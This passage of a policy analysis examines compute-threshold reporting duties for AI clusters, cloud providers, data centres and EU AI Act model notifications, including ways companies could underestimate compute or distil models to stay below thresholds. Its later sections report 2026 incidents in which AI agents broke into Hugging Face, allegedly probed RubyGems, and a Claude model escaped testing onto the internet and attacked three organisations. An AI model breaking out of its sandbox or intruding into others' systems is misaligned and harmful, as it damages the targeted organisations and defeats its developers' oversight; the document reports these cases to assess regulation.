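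Neither the satellites nor the order's three facts show who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's older cluster database, warns that a machine's location need not indicate its user, because cloud services allow remote access. Epoch AI adds that AI companies' deals to rent capacity at particular sites are often secret. Its data list OpenAI as only a "speculative" user of CoreWeave's Norwegian site and name no user for a large Microsoft site in San Antonio.

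A developer can also divide one run between several sites. Two clusters in different cities, each at half the threshold, could together complete a 10^26-operation run in 29 days if the developer coordinated them efficiently. The owner of each would have nothing to report unless the link between them counted as data centre networking. If two different companies owned the clusters, each might not know what the other was hosting.

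### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

The order dealt with rented clusters separately. A foreign developer that trained a model from abroad on American chips was not a "covered U.S. person" under BIS's proposal, so the American cloud company was the only party the government could easily require to report.

Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 therefore required the Commerce Department to propose a second rule, which it published on 29 January 2024. The department based the rule on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). The proposed requirement that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders, much as banks verify theirs, came from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. Executive Order 14110 added reports on training. If a foreign customer used an American cloud service to train a large model that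 could assist in malicious cyber activity, the company would have to report the customer's identity and the training run to the department. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to supply the same information about their own customers.

Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted as large only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of 10^20 OP/s in a single data centre. Requiring both made the test easy to avoid. A foreign customer who rented half such a cluster for 58 days, or split the run between two data centres, would have exceeded 10^26 operations without meeting the cluster condition.

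The cloud company would also have had to work out what its customer was doing. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty depended on the company's "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result" in such training. Awareness of a high probability counted as knowledge, so a company could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* adds that the proposal provided for civil and criminal penalties.

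A cloud company can calculate the most computation a customer could have used for training. A customer who rents 60,000 H100s for 30 days can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. But the bill would look the same if the customer were using the chips to answer questions from millions of users. Since a company would have faced penalties for failing to report but none for reporting unnecessarily, a cautious one would have reported every foreign customer of that size. A customer who divided the work equally between two companies would have stayed below 10^26 operations at each.

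A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the proposal as not enacted, two months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and the department seems not to have issued a final rule since. The revocation removed the instruction to collect training reports, but the identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, proposed a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer complained that adversaries could get around export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reporting helps when a company is already suspicious and willing to speak. The 2024 proposal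 would have produced reports even on customers who seemed respectable, and a government needs such reports to know how much training foreign developers do on American chips.

### The EU's energy register

The European Union already runs a register of data centres. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report on energy use and sustainability, and the duty depends on electrical power instead of computing speed. CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres* gives the threshold as 500 kilowatts of installed power for computing equipment. At the Norwegian site's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 240 B200s, whereas the American cluster threshold is equivalent to 20,000 B200s at 8-bit precision. The EU duty also applies to data centres that do no AI work.

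Each operator reports the data centre's name, location, owner and type, which covers two of the three facts that section 4.2(a)(ii) required. Operators also report figures on energy, water, waste heat, computing equipment and data traffic. The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre industry's association, EUDCA. The European Commission publishes the contents of its database only in aggregated form.

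Complete data has been hard to obtain. In the first year, operators could leave out figures they had no system to collect, according to the Uptime Institute, a data centre research and certification body. Shared buildings pose a more lasting problem because the operator, which supplies the power and cooling, must report on servers its tenants own, and the tenants may regard the details as confidential. The Uptime Institute recommends that tenants report their equipment directly, under an anonymous identifier, once it uses more than 100 to 250 kilowatts.

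Owners of AI clusters would face a milder version of this problem. They know which chips they have because they bought them, though the landlord of the building may not. The American duty fell on whoever acquired or possessed the cluster, so it avoided the EU's difficulty over equipment. The difficulty would have returned once officials asked what the chips were doing, since only the customer renting them would know.

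The European Commission (2026) has drafted a common rating scheme that builds on the data reported to the register. In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), Uptime Institute thought that operators would broadly accept the proposed label but criticised it for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment.

### American bills on data centres

Since Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, members of Congress have proposed several duties to report on data centres, mostly out of concern about electricity, water and household bills. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no binding federal energy standard applies specifically to private data centres, and that an agency usually has to spend months getting approval before it can collect information on them.

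Senator Richard Durbin introduced the most detailed of these bills, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would apply to data centres with a peak demand of at least 25 MW. Operators would report each month's energy and water use once a year, with projections for the next five years, but would not have to report what chips a site contains. Anyone planning to build or expand a site of that size would also have to report, so officials would learn of new sites before they opened. The reports would go to the states, or to federal agencies where a state had no programme, and the federal agencies would fine negligent operators $20,000 a day.

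The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in June, would cover facilities above 50 MW that house equipment for training or running AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Their operators would have to report environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency could penalise an operator whose report was six months late. Reporting was voluntary in a 2024 version of the bill.

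The table converts these thresholds into numbers of B200 chips, using the power consumption of the Norwegian site. For the two bills, it also allows for cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI estimates add 20% to 50%.

| Duty | Threshold | Approximate number of B200s | Main contents of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 OP/s | 20,000 at 8-bit precision, 40,000 at 16-bit | Existence, location, computing power |
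| EU database | 500 kilowatts for computing equipment | 240 | Owner, location, energy, water, equipment |
| Durbin's bill | 25 MW | 8,000 to 10,000 | Energy and water use, five-year projections |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act (bill) | Over 50 MW | 16,000 to 20,000 | Environmental impacts |

With current chips, a 50 MW threshold would catch roughly the same sites as the order's threshold. This is partly a coincidence, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, which uses the less powerful H20 chip, has 169 MW for computing equipment but only about 6 × 10^19 OP/s at 8-bit precision. CoreWeave's Norwegian site has a quarter of Zhangbei's power and more than one and a half times its computing speed. As chips become more efficient, a cluster of 10^20 OP/s will eventually need less than 50 MW, and later less than 25 MW.

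Other bills would require different information. The Data Center Oversight Act, introduced by Representative Eugene Vindman in late October, would make operators disclose who owns each site and whether the owner has signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that fines could reach $1 million a day, fifty times the figure in Durbin's bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* is closest to the order's approach because its definition includes facilities with "high-density clusters" of AI chips, although that phrase sets no minimum speed. Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use* describes a Republican bill under which the Energy Department would report to Congress on the consumption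 of large data centres that receive federal support or faster permits.

Those of these bills that set a minimum size do so in megawatts. Officials could use the reports to find large sites and, under Vindman's bill, their owners, but they would have to estimate the computing power much as Epoch AI does. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

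## The notification duty in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must notify the European Commission if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is located. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

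The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* lists as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendment seems to have left the notification procedure unchanged. The European Commission's online edition of the Act labels passages that the Omnibus changed, but its *Article 52*, current to 27 July 2026, has no such labels.

### Articles 51 and 52

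artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that does not reopen the Act itself.

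Article 52(1) attaches the duty to high-impact capabilities and does not mention compute. Read literally, it would require a provider to notify the Commission of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP if that model matched the best available. The European Commission takes a narrower view in its answers to companies' questions, saying that a provider below 10^25 FLOP need not notify unless the Commission designates its model. In practice, compute therefore triggers the duty, and the Commission may have to find unusually efficient models itself.

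The provider must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The notice must contain the information needed to show this. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that is mainly the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, so a notice can fit on a page. BIS would have followed up each notice with questions about security and testing.

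These guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk.

If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model that crosses the threshold, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it. All the duties that come with the classification then apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, not from the day of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy and use of tools. In that case the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider, which is fair because the provider could not have predicted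 the designation from training compute alone.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It sets no deadline for the first list and does not specify what an entry must contain. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, which could matter a good deal because a provider may have to notify the Commission months before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. The list differs from a usual register because a provider does not apply to join it or renew an entry, and nothing in Article 52 makes the provider wait for a reply before training or releasing the model.

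### What counts towards the threshold

The Act refers to a model's "cumulative" compute. The European Commission interprets this as all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions that the Commission may revise as methods change.

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
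| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, including samples the company throws away | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the company merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one (distillation) | No |
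| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

Distillation is the exception with the largest effect. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP and uses its outputs to train a smaller model. The compute used to generate private training data with the parent counts towards the smaller model's total, but the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent does not. The smaller model could reach the market with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a parent trained with far more compute than the threshold.

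Providers can choose how to estimate the total. One method is the formula of six operations per parameter and token. The other starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

For models, all operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so a company cannot reduce its total by training in 8-bit arithmetic. BIS left open whether the same is true for clusters.

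The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 therefore stays within the margin even if the true total is 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission allows this margin because providers have to estimate before training is complete. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use, so the margin becomes harder to justify as measurements replace forecasts.

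### A run from allocation to notice

Under Article 52(1), the two-week notification period usually begins when a provider learns that a model will meet the compute threshold, before the model has met it. Companies allocate chips before a large run starts, and the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute at that stage. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the two weeks begin then.

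As a hypothetical example, suppose that on 4 January 2027 a company allocates 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a model that it intends to sell in Europe. It plans 60 days of pre-training and 30 days of reinforcement learning. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, pre-training comes to

4,000 chips × 5.18 × 10^6 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The reinforcement learning takes half as long on the same chips and adds 4.1 × 10^24 operations. The company will also have an existing model with 150 billion parameters write 3 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 9 × 10^23. All of it counts, even if the company keeps only a third of the text. The total is 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

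| Date in 2027 | Event | Compute so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Company allocates the chips and estimates the total | 0 |
| 18 January | Last day to notify | Up to 9 × 10^23 |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts, with the synthetic data complete | 9 × 10^23 |
| 2 April | Reinforcement learning starts | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 8 April | Total passes 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 May | Training ends | 1.3 × 10^25 |
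| 1 June | Company releases the model | 1.3 × 10^25 |

If the two weeks ran only from when training crossed the threshold, the notice would be due on 22 April, when training is nearly over. The knowledge clause makes the deadline 94 days earlier. If only pre-training compute counted, as Heim and Koessler proposed, the total would be 8.2 × 10^24 and the company would not have to notify at all.

A company could put off its estimate until the day before training starts. In this example, it would have to notify by 14 February, 13 days into the run. The American quarterly timetable could have left BIS uninformed for 75 days. The European duty also requires prompt notice of a change of plan, which BIS's quarterly timetable would not have required. If the company had intended to skip most of the reinforcement learning but added it on 15 March, it would have had to notify by 29 March.

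The guidelines call for notice when a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but it remains uncertain how sure the provider has to be. A provider that has reserved chips for a second training phase but has not decided whether to run it could argue for or against having to give notice.

### Modified models

Developers keep training models after release, and other companies build on them. For the original provider, the European Commission treats everything that descends from one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever names the company sells it under, so later training adds to the same compute total. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later, and its provider would then have two weeks to notify the Commission.

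Under the same rule, one notice can cover several years of releases. A company that uses reinforcement learning to make a much more capable version of a base model it has already notified does not need to submit a new notice under Article 52(1). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that, because of the rule, this grace period may also cover a new release built on an old pre-training run.

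Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the new provider must send its own notice. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Few companies use that much compute to modify someone else's model.

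A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, instead uses a third of the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, this is always lower than a third of the model's actual training compute. For Llama, it would be three quarters lower.

This test leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is over the threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the first company's own model is still under the threshold. On these indicative figures, nobody has to notify. If the second company had used 4 × 10^24, it would have become the provider of a model at 1.3 × 10^25, because the compute used to train the existing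 weights counts towards the total.

### The duties that come with the classification

A purely informational duty would end with the notice. In the AI Act, the same threshold also brings the safety duties of Article 55. As the European Commission summarises them, the provider must

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level
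- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and other attacks.

Unlike Executive Order 14110, Article 55 requires providers to run red-team tests and act on what they find. Open-source providers of models with systemic risk also lose their usual exemption from keeping technical documentation for the authorities.

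Legally, these duties depend on the model rather than on the notice. In the example, they begin on 8 April, when the total passes 10^25, 80 days after the deadline for notifying. The Commission also expects providers to assess risks over a model's whole lifecycle, which it counts from the start of pre-training, so a careful company would begin sooner. A provider may argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

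In practice, notification still has a downside for a company, because the AI Office then knows whom to question. Heim and Koessler recommended examining a model before imposing heavy duties. The AI Act partly reverses that order, since the heavy duties apply first and the examination can remove them. The European threshold therefore can't be defended on the grounds that a false alarm only means filling in a form.

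### Late notices and low estimates

A company that wants to avoid the safety duties in Article 55 can notify late or give a low estimate of its training compute. Notifying late gains it little, because the duties start on the same date regardless and the late notification is a separate infringement, in addition to any the company commits later. The delay does give the company a few months to train without questions from the AI Office, which may appeal to it if it expects difficult questions.

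A low estimate is more tempting, because none of the duties apply below 10^25. In the example, the true total of 1.32 × 10^25 is 33% above the reported estimate of 9.9 × 10^24, just outside the permitted margin. If the true total had been 1.25 × 10^25, the same estimate would have been within the margin. The margin covers only estimates made in good faith, but the AI Office would need the company's internal planning documents to prove bad faith.

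The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for negligence alone, and can fine it separately for supplying incorrect or misleading information. It has held these powers since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

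The fine's deterrent effect depends on the company's size and the chance of discovery. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If complying with Article 55 would cost it €3 million for one model, concealment has a higher expected cost than compliance when the chance of discovery is above 1%. For a company with a turnover of €100 million and the same compliance cost, the maximum fine is €15 million and the threshold is 20%. These figures overstate the deterrent, since the Commission must keep fines proportionate and would seldom impose the maximum for a missed notice alone. However, the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall, which could cost a company far more than the fine.

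Large developers also have little to gain from failing to notify. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet Article 55. They already do much of what the article requires for their leading models, so hiding one would save them little work. It would also be hard, because those models are widely known to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

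The temptation to understate training compute is greatest for a smaller company just above the threshold. Outsiders could hardly detect a false estimate, since estimates from benchmark scores are too rough. Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation that covers the computational resources they used, and the AI Office can ask to see it, so a false estimate would have to match those records too. But open-source providers below the threshold are exempt from keeping this documentation. A low estimate would therefore free them from both the safety duties and the records most likely to expose it, and the AI Office would have to use its general power to request information.

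A company can also stay below the threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or by distilling a larger model and leaving that model's training compute out of the total. Fines do not deter either practice because both are legal.

### Models that stay inside the company

The most serious legal dispute is over whether the duty covers models that a company uses itself and does not sell. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market. Article 2(8) adds that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market or in service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, a company would not have to notify the Commission of a model it trained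 and used only in-house, however powerful the model was.

The opposing case begins with the meaning of "placing on the market." *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two ways internal use could qualify. The first is to read the phrase broadly enough to include a company making a model available to its own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading would blur the Act's distinction between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

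The second route, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, relies on recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs an interface, tools and access to computers before staff can use it to write code or run experiments, and with those it is part of a system. Nearly every serious internal use would therefore bring the model into scope.

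However, recital 97 also contains an exception. The duties do not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission bases its own position on this passage. In its guidelines, it treats internal use as market placement if the use is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the Union. In later answers to companies, the Commission writes "at least if", which leaves room for other cases.

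The Commission's reading fits the recital better than either alternative because it gives effect to both the inclusion and the exception. A court could still reject it. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override one, and for models Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. The reading also depends on what counts as "essential". A model that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model is arguably essential to that product, but the company could reply that its engineers would have built the product without it, only more slowly.

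Article 2(6) separately excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this exclusion is narrow, since a recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. The exclusion would cover a model built only to study how neural networks work, but not one that helps build the company's next product.

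Whether the Act covers in-house models became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) used the case to argue that companies cannot assume that in-house models are out of scope. By October, lawyers were openly disputing how far the Act applies to such incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

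The readings lead to very different dates for early notice. Suppose the company that allocates its chips on 4 January 2027 builds the model for its own engineers. They start using it on 3 May to write the software behind a product sold in Europe, and on 1 October the company decides to release the model itself. If only release counts, the notice is due on 15 October. If this internal use counts and the company planned it from the start, the notice is due on 18 January, 270 days earlier. If internal use counts but nobody planned it, and it became essential only on 3 May, the notice is due on 17 May.

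Some defenders of the wider scope would not accept the January date. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) to mean that the Act does not apply until a company deploys a model, internally or externally, so pre-training alone triggers no duties. Applied strictly, this reading would also delay the notice for models that a company openly intends to sell. The words in Article 52(1) about knowing in advance would then matter only when a provider further trains a model already in use. The recital on early notice supports the opposite reading, because such notice is meant to let the AI Office anticipate which models will reach the market. Article 52(1) is probably better read as a specific exception to the general rule for research.

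That view helps only with models that a company intends to place on the market. The European Commission refers to companies training a model "with a view to" doing so. So on the narrow reading, the duty to give early notice depends on an intention that the AI Office cannot observe, and a company could describe any run as research until two weeks before it had to decide. The delay can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

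The narrow reading also widens the gap that distillation leaves in the notification duty. If a company keeps a parent model trained with 10^26 FLOP in-house and sells a smaller model distilled from it at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it does not have to notify the Commission about either. On the Commission's own reading, the parent might well be in scope, because the product could not exist without it. The company would then have to notify the Commission about the parent, even though customers use the smaller model.

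## What the European Commission learned from notifications

The European Commission has not disclosed how many notifications it has received since the duty began on 2 August 2025, who sent them or which models they concerned. Its fullest public account is one answer on its help page for the AI Act, where it mentions the duty and writes that its AI Office has "therefore received information" since 2025. This implies that some notifications arrived.

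### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would fill part of the gap. The Commission does not appear to have published one in the sixteen months since the notification duty began. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that at a press briefing on 11 September 2026, the Commission would not discuss which model versions were available in the EU.

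The need to keep unannounced models confidential explains only part of this. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a statement from DIGITAL SME, a trade association of smaller technology companies, describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a released product available in Europe, so its existence is no longer a secret. The Commission could keep unreleased models off the list and add each one on the day it reaches the market.

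Even an exact count of notices would be hard to interpret. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list all predate August 2025, so the grace period may cover all of them, and providers could have sent the Commission no notices about them without breaking the law. One notice can also cover a whole family of models, so a company with five models may have sent only one.

The number of notifications should rise. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. A list of notified models with tens more entries would reveal less about which models are at the frontier, but it would still show which companies had accepted that the duty applied to them.

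### A year of dialogue without powers

For the first year, the AI Office could not demand documents or impose fines. It used the information it received to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission called them the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for checking compliance and said they would continue, and perhaps intensify, once the Office had enforcement powers.

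On this account, a notice mainly served to start a dialogue. The Commission has not published the contents of these dialogues or any example of a company that changed its practices because of one, so the dialogues' results are about as hard to judge as those of the 2024 American survey.

In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming in these conversations but that larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi 2026). The larger companies even held back on the summary of training data that the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, remembers the AI Office's approach in this period as "very cooperative". Both descriptions may be accurate, since a regulator can be on good terms with a company and still get few documents from it. If the official was right, the AI Office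 was getting less information from the larger companies, which are the most likely to have models above the threshold.

The Commission had also planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during its year without enforcement powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). For most of the year, the AI Office had to depend on what providers told it and on public information.

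It also had few people to do the reading. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. That is little more than one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, not counting models released since. A one-page notice takes minutes to read, but a serious discussion of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities could occupy several specialists for weeks.

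### The formal requests of August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Press reports gave the impression of one large safety inquiry. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), for example, described requests to dozens of companies after a series of incidents.

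According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the AI Office sent two sets of questions. It asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and it asked some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not disclose how many developers received the safety and security questions, or which ones. She said some providers did not receive them because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with those providers for months. The number of companies asked about copyright therefore can't be used to estimate how many providers have models with systemic risk.

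The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them to Euractiv, covered

- how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

She later told the scientific panel, according to Constantin, that the AI Office had also asked whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. None of these questions is about training compute or whether a model exists. After a year of notices and dialogues, the AI Office was asking for information that a notice leaves out. It may have heard some of the answers before and wanted them on record, since the Commission can fine a company for a false reply to a formal request.

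The requests also suggest that the AI Office had its own working list of providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler writes that these providers received additional questions about their safety duties under Article 55, so officials must have decided which providers belonged in that class. The officials could have identified them from notifications, but also from the list of companies that had signed the code of practice or from the technology press.

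### Waiting for Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows that knowing a model exists does little to help a regulator. The model is unusually good at hacking, and since June 2026 Anthropic has released it only to a limited number of approved partners. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access and was testing the model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for this access. It came three months after the selected partners received the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

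European officials knew about the Mythos line well before September. Before the AI Office gained its powers in August, Agence Europe had reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to a Mythos model. A notification could have given officials the model's training compute, but they needed to use the model to find out what they wanted to know, which was what it could do to European computer systems.

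The powers that began in August allow the Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it. They may have contributed to ENISA gaining access 39 days later, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a formal demand. He added that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Both companies were under the same notification duty but gave ENISA access at different times, and the difference seems to have come from negotiation.

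### What the AI Office knew about the agent incidents

An incident in July 2026 showed a limit to what the AI Office can learn from notifications. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the agent. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had been responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. A complete register of models would not have helped Hugging Face identify the intruder sooner, because an entry giving a model's developer and training compute contains nothing that an investigator could match with the traces in a server log.

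Brando Benifei, who was rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The complaint is only partly right, because OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) both confirm this. The order of events is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, which has no identifiable publisher, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. In Anthropic's separate incident, a Claude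 model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

If the official was right, Benifei's complaint still holds for members of parliament and the public, who had no access to the private reports. Either way, the AI Office depended on the company responsible to tell it. The relevant duty was also the one in Article 55 to report serious incidents, rather than the Article 52 duty to notify. With an Article 52 notification, officials would at most have known beforehand that one of the models existed.

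Incident reports also have gaps. On 11 September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in it. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

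Of these three cases, OpenAI formally reported only the most serious. Euractiv infers that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly, which is possible because the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If they are right, a company could lawfully not report an event that the AI Office's staff would have wanted to examine.

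The Commission took a harder public tone in September, warning companies to take incident reporting seriously. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", according to Cornelißen. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientists about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

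The European Commission took a more practical step by opening channels that bypass a company's management. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had proposed a similar channel to BIS in 2024. In the RubyGems case, outsiders found what the company had not reported, so the AI Office has good reason to want its own informants.

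### Three explanations for the gaps

The AI Office may have learned little from notifications because they contain little useful information, because the duty does not cover some models, or because some providers do not send them. Each problem would require a different remedy.

#### Notices do not describe behaviour

A notice contains little beyond an estimate of training compute, and that is enough to explain most of the gaps of 2026. More or earlier notices, even perfect ones about every model involved, would not have given ENISA access to Mythos 5, warned the AI Office of the break-in at Hugging Face or revealed what happened at RubyGems.

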